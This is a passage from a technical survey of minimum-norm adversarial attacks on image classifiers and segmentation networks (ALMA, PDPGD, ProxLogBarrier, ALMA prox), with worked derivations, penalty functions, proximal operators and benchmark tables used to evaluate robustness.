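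Rony, who led the work on both DDN and ALMA, explains in his doctoral thesis, *Optimization Problems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), that DDN and several later attacks were efficient but too closely tied to one distance. FMN covers more norms, but each one needs its own projection. ALMA needs only the gradient of the distance, so it can also minimise distances that have no projection formula.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

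The method dates from 1969 and is a standard way to solve optimisation problems with constraints. Let D be any distance between the altered image and the original, and let h be a constraint value that is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The method minimises

D(x + δ, x) + P(h(x + δ), ρ, μ),

where P is a penalty function with two adjustable numbers. The multiplier μ is the penalty weight at the decision boundary, and the penalty parameter ρ controls how quickly the weight changes on either side of it. The textbook algorithm repeats three steps.

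1. Hold μ and ρ fixed and minimise the objective over δ, at least approximately.
2. Set μ to the slope of P at the constraint value just reached.
3. If the constraint value has not improved enough since the previous round, multiply ρ by a factor greater than 1.

The slope of P measures how strongly the objective penalises a small increase in h. It equals μ at the boundary, and is larger where the classifier is right and smaller where it is wrong. Step 2 therefore raises the weight after a failure and lowers it after a success. The weight stops changing only when h is zero, which is where the smallest adversarial perturbation lies.

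A simpler method would drop the multiplier and penalise only the square of the violation. In the two-pixel example, with margin 1 + 3δ1 + 4δ2, minimising ‖δ‖² + (ρ/2)·max(m, 0)² leaves a margin of 2/(2 + 25ρ). That is 0.074 for ρ = 1 and 0.0008 for ρ = 100, so the image stays correctly classified however large ρ is. Raising ρ also makes the problem harder to solve. At ρ = 100 the objective curves about 1,250 times as sharply along the margin's gradient as at right angles to it, so a step small enough for the steep direction makes almost no progress in the flat one. As *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains, the multiplier reduces this ill-conditioning because ρ no longer has to be very large for the constraint to hold.

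The penalty's curvature also helps with non-convex problems such as attacks on neural networks. With a fixed weight and a purely linear penalty, the nearest adversarial example may not be a minimum of the objective. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) states that, for the classical quadratic penalty and under regularity assumptions, a large enough penalty parameter makes the objective strictly convex around any strict local solution, even where the original Lagrangian is not.

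### The penalty function P2

The best-known penalty function for inequality constraints is PHR, named after Powell, Hestenes and Rockafellar. Its slope, max(0, μ + ρh), has a corner at h = −μ/ρ, so PHR's second derivative jumps there. In *Numerical comparison of Augmented Lagrangian algorithms for nonconvex problems*, Birgin, Castillo and Martínez (2004) call this jump PHR's main drawback and the main reason for the many alternatives. Their comparison eventually covered 65 methods, according to *On the global convergence of a general class of augmented Lagrangian methods*.

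Rony and colleagues chose one of these alternatives, P2:

- for h ≥ 0, P2 = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6, with slope μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2;
- for h < 0, P2 = μh/(1 − ρh), with slope μ/(1 − ρh)².

The two halves have the same value, slope and second derivative at h = 0. The slope never reaches zero, while PHR's slope is zero once the image is far enough inside the misclassified region. The last term of the positive half doesn't contain μ, so a multiplier that has become tiny can still recover quickly after a failure.

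With μ = 1, the slope of P2 depends on ρ as follows.

| Constraint value h | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.444 | 0.25 | 0.111 |

A larger ρ pushes harder towards misclassification, but it also makes the weight fall more abruptly once the image has crossed the boundary.

The two-pixel example shows how the multiplier reaches the right weight. In the run below, the distance is the squared ℓ2 length and the constraint value is the margin. The run starts from μ = 1 and solves step 1 exactly in every round.

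| Round | Multiplier μ | Margin reached | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.321 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.186 | −0.324 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.106 | −0.098 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.088 | −0.032 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.083 | −0.010 | 0.202 |
| 6 | 0.081 | −0.003 | 0.201 |

The multiplier converges to 0.08, the threshold that Carlini–Wagner's binary search would have to find, and the length converges to the true minimum of 0.2. ρ stays at 1 because every round satisfies the constraint. The method also works when μ starts too low. From μ = 0.01, the next two values are 0.057 and 0.072.

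### From full rounds to single gradient steps

Each row of that table requires a complete minimisation. On a neural network, six rounds of 100 steps would take 600 gradients, and shorter rounds might stop far from the minimum. The textbook algorithm would therefore lose much of the advantage over Carlini–Wagner's nine searches. ALMA instead updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step. One iteration goes as follows.

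1. Run x + δ through the network and compute the constraint value h. If the network misclassifies the image and the distance is the smallest so far, save the perturbation.
2. Compute the slope of P2 at h and move μ part of the way towards it.
3. If the attack has not yet found any misclassified image and h is not improving enough, increase ρ.
4. Compute the gradient of D + P2 with respect to δ, take a step against it, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1.

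Each iteration makes two queries, as in DDN and FMN.

ALMA uses DLR as h, which is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The choice of h matters more here than in FMN because the constraint value sets the penalty weight. In the earlier rescaling example, the margins were 2, 20 and 200. If h were the margin, the slope of P2 at ρ = μ = 1 would be 7, 241 and 20,401. DLR is 0.5 in all three cases, so the slope is always 2.125. DLR also never exceeds 1 for a correctly classified image, which limits how far a single failure can raise the multiplier.

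#### Averaging the multiplier

Updating the multiplier after a single gradient step creates a new problem because the image has hardly moved, so the current constraint value is a poor guide to where a full minimisation would have ended. If μ were set directly to the slope, it would more than double at h = 0.5 and fall by more than half at h = −0.5. The attack could then oscillate, pushing the image far past the boundary while the weight is high and letting it return while the weight is low.

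ALMA therefore uses a moving average. With an averaging factor of 0.9, the new multiplier is

0.9 × old multiplier + 0.1 × slope.

When ρ = μ = 1, a constraint value of 0.5 gives a slope of 2.125 and raises μ only to 1.1125. A value of −0.5 gives a slope of 0.444 and lowers μ only to 0.944.

These smaller changes damp the swings but also slow the search for the right weight. Since the slope is always positive, a factor of 0.9 lets μ fall by less than 10% per step. Going from 1 to 0.08, as in the two-pixel example, would take at least 24 steps. The textbook algorithm needed only a few rounds, but each of ALMA's steps takes only one gradient.

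#### When to stop raising ρ

In the textbook algorithm, ρ can grow throughout the run and never shrinks. This would be harmful once ALMA reaches the decision boundary, where the image crosses back and forth. The algorithm would count each return to the correctly classified side as a lack of progress and could increase ρ again. These increases would make the penalty steeper on one side of the boundary and flatter on the other, just when the attack needs to make small corrections.

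ALMA therefore raises ρ only until it finds its first adversarial example. The growing penalty helps on images that are hard to misclassify. Afterwards, ρ stays fixed and only μ adjusts the balance between distance and misclassification.

#### The first step and the later decay

The length of the gradient depends on the network, the image and the distance, so one fixed step size could move some images much too far and others hardly at all. ALMA scales the first step to produce a perturbation of a chosen size, measured in the distance it is minimising, such as ℓ2 or LPIPS.

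ALMA begins to decay the step size for each image only once it has found an adversarial example to refine, which may happen early or late in the run. DDN and FMN decay theirs from the start, so their steps could become very small before they reach the boundary of a robust network.

These changes make ALMA practical, but the convergence theory no longer applies to it. In the 2005 version of their work, Birgin and colleagues prove convergence under a strong regularity condition for methods that solve a subproblem in each round. ALMA instead takes one gradient step per round, on a non-convex network, so the evidence for it is experimental.

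### Minimising colour and perceptual distances

The ℓp norms treat all pixels and colours alike, but people do not. Suppose viewers are twice as sensitive to changes in the second pixel of the two-pixel example, so that the distance is

D(δ) = √(δ1² + 4δ2²).

The best perturbation is then about (−0.231, −0.077), at a distance of 0.277. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation, (−0.12, −0.16), is at a distance of 0.342 by the same measure, which is 23% larger. Rescaling it does not help because its direction is wrong, so an attack has to minimise the intended distance from the beginning.

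FMN could do so here with a new projection, since the allowed set is a simple ellipse. But if the distance is computed by a complicated formula or a neural network, there is generally no quick way to project, meaning to find the nearest image within a given distance. ALMA only has to differentiate the distance, which standard software does automatically. The same is true of Carlini–Wagner, so the natural baseline is a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same distance in place of the ℓ2 term.

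CIEDE2000 is a formula for the perceived difference between two colours. It compares their lightness, colour strength and hue, with corrections for parts of the colour range where people notice differences more or less easily. Two changes of equal length in red, green and blue values can therefore have different CIEDE2000 values. An attack that minimises CIEDE2000 can put more of the change where viewers are less likely to notice it.

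LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two whole images by running each through a neural network and measuring the difference between the network's activations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike. It can therefore respond to changes in texture and structure that a pixel-by-pixel colour formula misses.

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with Carlini–Wagner baselines for both distances. Across all their experiments, which also included ℓ1 and ℓ2, they report competitive results with similar or less computation. ALMA saves computation by not searching for a weight. It makes at most 2,000 queries in 1,000 steps, whereas a Carlini–Wagner attack that tries nine weights for 1,000 iterations each can make 18,000.

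An attack that is competitive overall may not be the tightest on every network and distance, so an evaluator who needs tight LPIPS distances could also run the slower attack on a sample of images and check whether it finds smaller distances.

Query counts include only passes through the attacked classifier, so they understate the computation in both LPIPS attacks. Every step also requires a forward and a backward pass through the network that computes LPIPS. If the classifier is small, these extra passes may take longer than the passes through the classifier.

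A small LPIPS distance is also weaker evidence of invisibility than it may seem. LPIPS is a neural network, and small adversarial changes can distort its output. An attack that minimises it may therefore find images that have a small LPIPS distance but look different to people. The distance found is still a valid upper bound on the smallest LPIPS distance, but only human viewers can confirm that the change is hard to see.

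### Starting scales, short runs and the missing ℓ∞ version

ALMA still needs some tuning for a new distance, because the user has to choose the size of the first perturbation. Rony and colleagues used a different value for each distance because the numerical scales differ too much for one value to work for all of them. Changing every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by one step on its 256-level scale gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.22 but an ℓ1 distance of 12. A first perturbation of size 1 would therefore be large in ℓ2 but tiny in ℓ1. For an unfamiliar distance, the user can try several values on a few images, which is easier than finding a separate penalty weight for every image.

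ALMA's ℓ1 results are weak with only 100 steps. This may be partly because the gradient of the ℓ1 norm has the same magnitude for every nonzero entry of the perturbation, however small the entry. If this gradient moves entries by 0.01 per step, an entry at 0.003 jumps to −0.007 instead of stopping at zero. Errors of 0.005 in all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image would add about 15 to the ℓ1 norm. These errors shrink as the step size decays, but a short run leaves fewer steps for that. FMN avoids this problem because its ℓ1 projection sets small entries to exactly zero.

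With a longer run, ALMA's result depends heavily on the network. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave ALMA up to 2,000 queries per image on five CIFAR-10 networks. An attack scores 100% if, for every image, it matches the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found.

| CIFAR-10 network | ALMA, ℓ1 | ALMA, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97% | 98.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra generated images | 96% | 98.4% |
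| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 87% | 62.5% |
| Certified defence | 55% | 82.8% |
| Defence with abrupt output jumps | 17% | 37.6% |

ALMA found an adversarial example for every image in all ten cases, so its success rate does not show that many of the perturbations were much too large. The last network uses the defence by Xiao and colleagues on which FAB also failed. Jumps in the network's output make the gradient a poor guide to the constraint value, and ALMA relies on both. Cinà and colleagues used the default settings throughout, so tuning might improve the lower scores, but an evaluator would first have to notice the problem, for instance by comparing ALMA's distances with those of another attack.

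The most important gap is that the ALMA paper offers no ℓ∞ version. The thesis describes the method as suitable for "many smooth discrepancy measures", but the ℓ∞ norm is not smooth, which is why Carlini and Wagner needed a separate ℓ∞ procedure. The multiplier does not help, because it changes the balance between distance and misclassification but not the gradient of the distance. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, kept the augmented Lagrangian for the constraints but replaced the gradient step on the norm with a proximal operator, which lowers the norm while staying close to the current point.

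## PDPGD (2021): updating the perturbation and the penalty weight together

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) used proximal operators in a minimum-norm attack a year before the segmentation attack did, and it covers ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The name stands for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, where the primal variable is the perturbation and the dual variable is the penalty weight. Like ALMA, PDPGD updates both at every step, so it needs no separate search for the weight. A simpler version, PDGD, replaces the proximal operator with an ordinary gradient step on the norm, which is slow for ℓ1 and impossible for ℓ0.

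### Why a fixed weight fails

For a fixed weight λ on the norm, the attack minimises

λ‖δ‖ + log(1 + e^m),

where m is the margin. The second term is the logistic loss. It is large while the classifier is right and falls towards zero as the image moves deeper into the misclassified region. The penalty weight is 1/λ.

In the two-pixel example under ℓ2, a perturbation of length s in the best direction has margin m = 1 − 5s, which reaches zero at the true distance, s = 0.2. The objective is then λs + log(1 + e^m), and its slope is zero where e^m/(1 + e^m) = λ/5. The minimum therefore lies at the true distance only when λ = 2.5.

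| λ | Penalty weight 1/λ | Margin reached | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.405 | 0.119 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.405 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.386 | 0.477 |

At λ = 4 the norm has so much weight that the best choice is no perturbation at all. At λ = 1 the perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin becomes more negative, even after the label has changed. The Carlini–Wagner penalty max(m, 0) doesn't have this effect because it is zero past the boundary. Matyasko and Chau preferred the logistic loss because it is differentiable everywhere, but using it makes the result more sensitive to the exact weight.

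For a linear margin, the right λ is half the dual norm of the gradient. Here, it is 2.5 under ℓ2, 2 under ℓ1 and 3.5 under ℓ∞. Like Carlini–Wagner's weight, it differs from image to image and depends on the scale of the scores.

### Two players with different functions

Matyasko and Chau describe the search as a game. One player chooses the perturbation and tries to lower

w₁‖δ‖ + w₂ log(1 + e^m),

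where the weights w₁ and w₂ are positive and add up to 1. The other player chooses the weights. It raises w₂ while the classifier still predicts the correct label and lowers it once the prediction is wrong. In the table above, it would raise the penalty weight in the first two rows and lower it in the last two, so the weight moves towards 0.4 from either side.

The second player tries to maximise w₂ times an indicator of whether the constraint is violated, so the indicator must equal 1 when the prediction is still y. The paper's formula instead sets it to 1 when the prediction differs from y, which would lead the second player to raise the penalty on images that are already misclassified. The accompanying text describes the correct rule. Even the corrected indicator would leave the weight unchanged after misclassification, because its value is then 0. It has to be negative, for example −1,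 to lower the weight.

The idea of giving the players different functions comes from *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018), where the goal was to train classifiers under fairness rules. Such rules often concern counts, such as the share of positive predictions that go to a minority group, and counts have no useful gradient. The first player needs a gradient, so it uses a smooth substitute for the constraint. The second player can use the true constraint, because the gradient of the objective with respect to the weight is simply the constraint's value.

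The attack's true constraint is that the image must be misclassified. If the second player also used the logistic loss, it would never lower the penalty weight, because that loss is positive even for misclassified images and is still 0.69 at the decision boundary. The weight would keep growing, and so would the perturbation.

The guarantee is weak because, when the players optimise different functions, it is computationally intractable in general to find a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its own choice. Cotter and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker kind of equilibrium, which *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) calls a semi-coarse-correlated equilibrium. Over the whole run, the first player could have gained almost nothing by sticking to one fixed choice, and the second could have gained almost nothing by consistently replacing one of its choices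 with another. A solution drawn at random from such a run is, on average, nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the constraint.

Very little of this carries over to PDPGD. The result concerns an average over many perturbations, while an attack has to return a single perturbation. The proof that a gradient method reaches the equilibrium assumes a convex objective and a convex substitute for the constraint, but a neural network's loss is not convex in the input. Cotter and colleagues say that their practical procedure "has no guarantees" on non-convex problems. The optimality bound compares the method's solution with the best solution for which the substitute is zero or negative. No such solution exists with the logistic loss, which is always positive, so the bound guarantees nothing.

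PDPGD returns the smallest misclassified perturbation it meets and, as with ALMA, only experiments can show how close that comes to the minimum.

### Deriving the proximal step

The first player's objective has a smooth part, the logistic loss, and a part that may have corners, the norm. PDPGD approximates only the smooth part. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δ, and t the step size. The next perturbation is the u that minimises

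λ‖u‖ + g·(u − δ) + ‖u − δ‖₂²/(2t).

The middle term is the linear approximation of the loss, and the last keeps u close to δ, where that approximation is reliable. Completing the square and multiplying by t turns the problem into

minimise τ‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂², with v = δ − tg and τ = tλ.

The point v is the result of an ordinary gradient step on the loss. Applying the proximal operator of the norm to v gives the solution u. Each iteration therefore takes a gradient step towards misclassification, shrinks the result by an amount that depends on τ, and then clips the pixels to their permitted range.

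The operator has a simple formula for each of the three norms:

- Under ℓ1, each entry becomes sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − τ, 0).
- Under ℓ2, the whole vector becomes v · max(1 − τ/‖v‖₂, 0).
- Under ℓ∞, the result is v minus the projection of v onto the ℓ1 ball of radius τ.

In all three cases, the operator subtracts the projection of v onto the dual-norm ball of radius τ. This rule, the Moreau decomposition, explains why the ℓ∞ operator needs an ℓ1 projection. The algorithm by Duchi and colleagues that FMN uses can also compute this projection.

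For v = (−0.6, −0.8) and τ = 0.3, the operators give:

| Norm | Result | Norm before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (−0.3, −0.5) | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.42, −0.56) | 1 → 0.7 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.55, −0.55) | 0.8 → 0.55 |

The ℓ1 operator works like FMN's ℓ1 projection, except that the amount subtracted from each entry is fixed at τ. The ℓ2 operator shortens the perturbation without changing its direction. The ℓ∞ operator cuts the largest entries down to a common level, chosen so that the cuts add up to τ, and leaves smaller entries unchanged. In the example, it takes 0.05 from the first entry and 0.25 from the second. Gradient descent on the ℓ∞ norm would lower only the largest entry, the problem Carlini and Wagner had to work around.

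The ℓ1 formula must subtract the threshold from the entry's absolute value. The PDPGD paper subtracts it from the entry itself, which would set every negative entry to zero, including both entries in this example.

The two-pixel example shows how the ℓ1 operator keeps a sparse perturbation unchanged at the minimum, (0, −0.25). With the right weight of λ = 2, the gradient of the logistic loss there is (1.5, 2). A gradient step of size t changes the first pixel by −1.5t and the second by −2t. The operator then moves each pixel toward zero by up to 2t, which returns the first to exactly zero and the second to −0.25. ALMA's gradient steps would make small entries jump back and forth across zero.

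The proximal step also converges faster in theory. On convex problems, its error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for subgradient descent, which uses subgradients in place of gradients at corners, where gradients don't exist. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many steps with the proximal method and a hundred times as many with subgradient descent. Attacks on networks are not convex problems, so these rates only motivate using the proximal step and don't guarantee faster convergence.

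For ℓ0, the corresponding operator keeps large entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

### Proximal Adam, the weight update and restarts

PDPGD takes its steps with Proximal Adam, which Melchior, Joseph and Moolekamp (*Proximal Adam*, 2019) developed for astronomy problems such as separating overlapping light sources. Adam divides each pixel's step by a running estimate of the size of that pixel's gradients, so every pixel has its own step size, and the proximal operator has to take that into account. In the ℓ1 example, Adam's division would make the gradient steps for both pixels about equally long. A common threshold could then no longer separate the two pixels, even though only the second should change because it is more sensitive.

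Melchior and colleagues warn that an ordinary proximal operator used this way gives results that are "feasible but not optimal". Their algorithm uses an inner loop to correct for the different step sizes, which requires no passes through the network. Rony and colleagues criticise PDPGD's optimiser for scaling the gradient step and the proximal operator differently, which can shift the end point even on convex problems. The inner loop removes this mismatch if it runs to convergence, so the criticism seems to apply only to implementations that omit the loop or stop it early.

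The theory of such optimisers is still developing. *Proximal Adam algorithm for nonsmooth composite optimization and linear convergence* (2026) proves fast convergence under an extra condition on the objective, but the objective of an attack on a neural network may not satisfy it.

PDPGD takes gradient steps on the logarithm of the penalty weight, so each update multiplies the weight and it can never become negative. The step size starts at 0.1, so one update changes the weight by about 10% if the second player's value is +1 or −1. At that rate, the weight would need about 14 increases in a row to grow from its starting value of 0.1 to the 0.4 of the two-pixel example. The step size falls to 0.01 by the end, when each update changes the weight by only 1%. A moving average smooths the weight further. ALMA, by contrast, adjusts its multiplier according to the size of the constraint value as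 well as its sign.

This gradual adjustment slows PDPGD at first. In Matyasko and Chau's tests without restarts, PDPGD overtook PGD on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network, but only after enough gradient computations. A better initial penalty weight shortened the delay.

Each run starts from a random perturbation and takes 500 iterations. After the chosen number of runs, the attack refines the best result for another 500 iterations. The total is 1,000 gradient computations per image with one start, 5,500 with 10 and 50,500 with 100. The last figure is close to the 54,007 that the DDN paper reports for Carlini–Wagner on MNIST.

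### Robust accuracy, and how much of the gain needs 100 starts

Matyasko and Chau tested PDPGD on the first 1,000 test or validation images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, with the same three kinds of network and the same five perturbation sizes as in the FAB study. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 15 combinations of network and perturbation size for each dataset. The single-start averages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were calculated from the paper's detailed results.

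| Dataset | Norm | Best other attack | PDPGD, 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 55.93 (DAA) | 57.44 | 56.00 | 55.15 |
| | ℓ2 | 34.66 (FAB) | 36.64 | 33.91 | 33.05 |
| | ℓ1 | 37.75 (FAB) | 41.21 | 34.19 | 32.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 31.61 (FAB) | 31.77 | 31.24 | 30.83 |
| | ℓ2 | 36.63 (FAB) | 36.48 | 36.09 | 35.89 |
| | ℓ1 | 20.76 (EAD) | 22.59 | 19.59 | 18.36 |
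| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 27.39 (PGD) | 28.05 | 27.54 | – |
| | ℓ2 | 32.70 (PGD) | 32.09 | 31.21 | – |
| | ℓ1 | 36.05 (EAD) | 38.19 | 35.21 | – |

DAA is another fixed-budget attack. DAA, FAB and PGD used 100 starts on the two smaller datasets and 10 on Restricted ImageNet, so PDPGD is at a disadvantage against them in the single-start column.

With its largest number of starts, PDPGD was the strongest attack in eight of the nine rows. The exception was ℓ∞ on Restricted ImageNet, where PGD won by 0.15 percentage points. Most of PGD's lead came from the ℓ2-trained network, which kept 39.1% accuracy against PGD and 41.2% against PDPGD at a perturbation size of 4/255. PGD was also faster there, taking 32,671 seconds for all five sizes compared with 38,719 for PDPGD, although the paper describes PDPGD's total running time as lower than PGD's.

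On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the improvement over the best rival attack with 10 starts was usually between half and three quarters of the improvement with 100. Under ℓ∞ on MNIST, 10 starts gave no improvement over the best rival. A single start beat every rival only under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

In the ℓ2 experiments on CIFAR-10, DDN ran for 1,000 iterations, so it can be compared with PDPGD at the same number of gradients. DDN left an average robust accuracy of 37.77%, and PDPGD with one start left 36.48%. Using 100 starts lowered PDPGD's figure by another 0.6 points but took about 50 times the computation. PDPGD with one start is therefore about as fast as DDN, which took 165 seconds. With 100 starts it took 10,054 seconds, about two-thirds of the 15,230 taken by Carlini–Wagner, the attack it was meant to replace.

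The table below lists mean perturbation sizes, which show where PDPGD's gains are large. In each cell, the first number is the best result of any other attack, and the second is PDPGD's result with its largest number of starts.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.065 / 0.063 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 6.04 / 5.87 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 0.320 / 0.316 | 1.12 / 1.06 | 3.48 / 2.32 |
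| MNIST, ℓ2-trained | 0.170 / 0.166 | 2.25 / 2.18 | 11.96 / 10.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0056 / 0.0054 | 0.206 / 0.202 | 2.83 / 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 0.0237 / 0.0232 | 0.715 / 0.695 | 5.63 / 5.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 0.0194 / 0.0188 | 0.698 / 0.682 | 7.79 / 7.16 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 0.0019 / 0.0018 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 15.61 / 13.48 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained | 0.0171 / 0.0167 | 2.28 / 2.10 | 40.42 / 47.87 |
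| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2-trained | 0.0154 / 0.0151 | 3.56 / 3.54 | 166.27 / 165.71 |

Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the improvement is mostly between 1% and 5%. Under ℓ1 it is often around 10%, and on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network it is 33%. The paper calls this last figure a 50% reduction, but 50% is how much larger FAB's mean is than PDPGD's. PDPGD lost only to EAD, on the ℓ∞-trained Restricted ImageNet network, where PDPGD's perturbations were 18% larger.

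Matyasko and Chau tuned the main settings of most attacks, including their own, separately for each network and dataset, but kept FAB at its recommended settings. They also ran Brendel–Bethge without repeats, although it benefits from repeated runs. Part of PDPGD's lead may therefore come from differences in tuning and computation.

### ProxLogBarrier: staying on the misclassified side

Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues used proximal steps before PDPGD, with the same operators, in the ProxLogBarrier attack, which they introduced in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (2019). Its forerunner, *The LogBarrier adversarial attack* (2019), starts far from the original image and approaches it by gradient descent, which requires a differentiable norm. ProxLogBarrier replaces that descent with proximal steps.

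The attack starts from an image with enough random noise to make the network misclassify it. It then minimises

‖δ‖ − b log(−m).

The logarithm is defined only for misclassified images, where −m is positive, and it acts as a barrier because the penalty grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. A finite step can still jump across the boundary, so the attack backtracks along the line to the previous image until the network misclassifies the result. The barrier weight b starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a quarter every 30 iterations, regardless of how the run is going. PDPGD, by contrast, can start anywhere and cross the boundary in both directions, and it adjusts its weight according to the current prediction.

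In the two-pixel example under ℓ2, the barrier objective is minimized by a perturbation of length 0.2 + b. This length is 0.3 at the initial weight, and after 30 reductions it exceeds 0.2 by less than 0.0001. Any sufficiently small b gives a good answer here, whereas the logistic loss needs one particular weight. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change the minimizing perturbation, because it only adds a constant to the logarithm. However, the attack never enters the correctly classified region, so a poor starting point can confine it to a distant part of the misclassified region.

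ProxLogBarrier's results vary widely. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.0029, about half of PGD's 0.0059, and its median ℓ2 distance was 0.115, against 0.132 for Carlini–Wagner. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it did slightly worse than PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, ProxLogBarrier did much worse than PGD, with a median distance of 0.067 against 0.0025. Using it alone would have overstated the network's median ℓ∞ distance by a factor of about 27. Pooladian and colleagues suspect that the decision boundaries are too irregular under this norm for an attack that has to follow them. They ran nearly all the competing attacks at their default settings, so ProxLogBarrier's favourable results may somewhat overstate its advantage. Matyasko and Chau discuss the attack but did not test it.

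The method also works for other measures with a computable proximal operator, such as total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. Minimising total variation on colour images often tinted the whole picture faintly, because a uniform change of colour has zero total variation.

### Semantic segmentation: one constraint for every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. To fool it completely, an attack has to change the prediction at every pixel, so the minimum-norm problem has one misclassification constraint per pixel. Images in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, have 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, which gives about two million constraints. Each constraint needs its own penalty weight, and binary search, which works for a single weight, can't find two million of them.

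ALMA prox, a 2022 attack by Rony and colleagues, gives each pixel its own multiplier and penalty parameter, and updates them as ALMA does. The constraint value is the DLR of that pixel's scores. The attack succeeds when at least 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified, so it can gradually drop the most difficult 1% during the run. Otherwise their multipliers would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. A common scaling factor for all constraints rises while fewer than 99% of the pixels are misclassified and falls afterwards.

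ALMA prox minimises the ℓ∞ norm with a proximal operator that includes the box constraint. PDPGD applies the operator without the box and clips afterwards, which can give a different result. Take v = (−0.6, −0.8) and τ = 0.3 again, and suppose the second pixel's value is 0.1, so it can fall by at most 0.1. PDPGD's operator gives (−0.55, −0.55), which clipping changes to (−0.55, −0.1). Most of the operator's shrinking was on the second pixel, which clipping would have cut back anyway. The exact solution with the box constraint is (−0.3, −0.1).

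ALMA prox finds the best perturbation by searching for the best upper limit on the size of its entries. For any limit, the best perturbation is v clipped to that limit and to the pixel range. The resulting objective is a convex function of this limit, so a ternary search can find the minimum by discarding a third of the remaining interval at each step. The search reaches a precision of 0.00001 in at most 29 steps, without any passes through the network. Like Adam, the attack scales each entry's gradient step by its recent gradients, but it also applies the same scaling in the proximal operator.

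Rony and colleagues adapted several classification attacks for comparison and gave each minimum-norm attack 500 iterations. They also tested DAG, an older segmentation attack that adds up gradients until enough pixels are misclassified, without minimising the norm. The table gives median ℓ∞ norms on Cityscapes in units of 1/255, with failed attacks counted as 255. DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer are ordinary segmentation networks, while DDC-AT is adversarially trained. The DAG column uses the larger of two step sizes. The targeted attacks aimed to make the network output a typical street layout without pedestrians or other small objects.

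| Network and task | DAG | FMN | PDPGD | ALMA prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, untargeted | 6.30 | 1.97 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| SegFormer, untargeted | 8.83 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| DDC-AT, untargeted | 16.99 | 37.54 | 43.61 | 0.81 |
| DeepLabV3+, targeted | 11.34 | 255 | 14.51 | 1.15 |
| SegFormer, targeted | 9.82 | 255 | 19.26 | 0.65 |
| DDC-AT, targeted | 31.60 | 255 | 255 | 3.64 |

On the two ordinary networks, ALMA prox's untargeted perturbations were at most a third the size of those from the next best attack, and on DDC-AT they were about a twentieth the size. The margins were narrower on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs. For example, in targeted attacks on DeepLabV3+, the perturbation size was 0.25 for ALMA prox and 0.28 for PDPGD.

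PDPGD's poor results on the harder tasks are probably related to how its weights were extended to many constraints. In the adapted version, the weights of the norm and of all the pixels add up to 1, so raising the weight of one pixel lowers all the others, whereas ALMA prox's multipliers are independent of each other. When Rony and colleagues let PDPGD drop difficult pixels as ALMA prox does, its weights began to oscillate, so they tested it without that feature. PDPGD doesn't have this problem in ordinary classification, where there is only one constraint.

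Most of ALMA prox's perturbations on ordinary networks would be lost if the image were saved in 8-bit format. If no entry changes by more than 0.24/255, rounding to the nearest of the 256 levels restores the original image exactly. An attacker who can only submit 8-bit images would have to change at least one entry by 1/255 or more. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested produces valid 8-bit images, so the distances measure the networks' sensitivity to unrounded inputs.

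## Attacks that change the fewest pixels (2019–2026)

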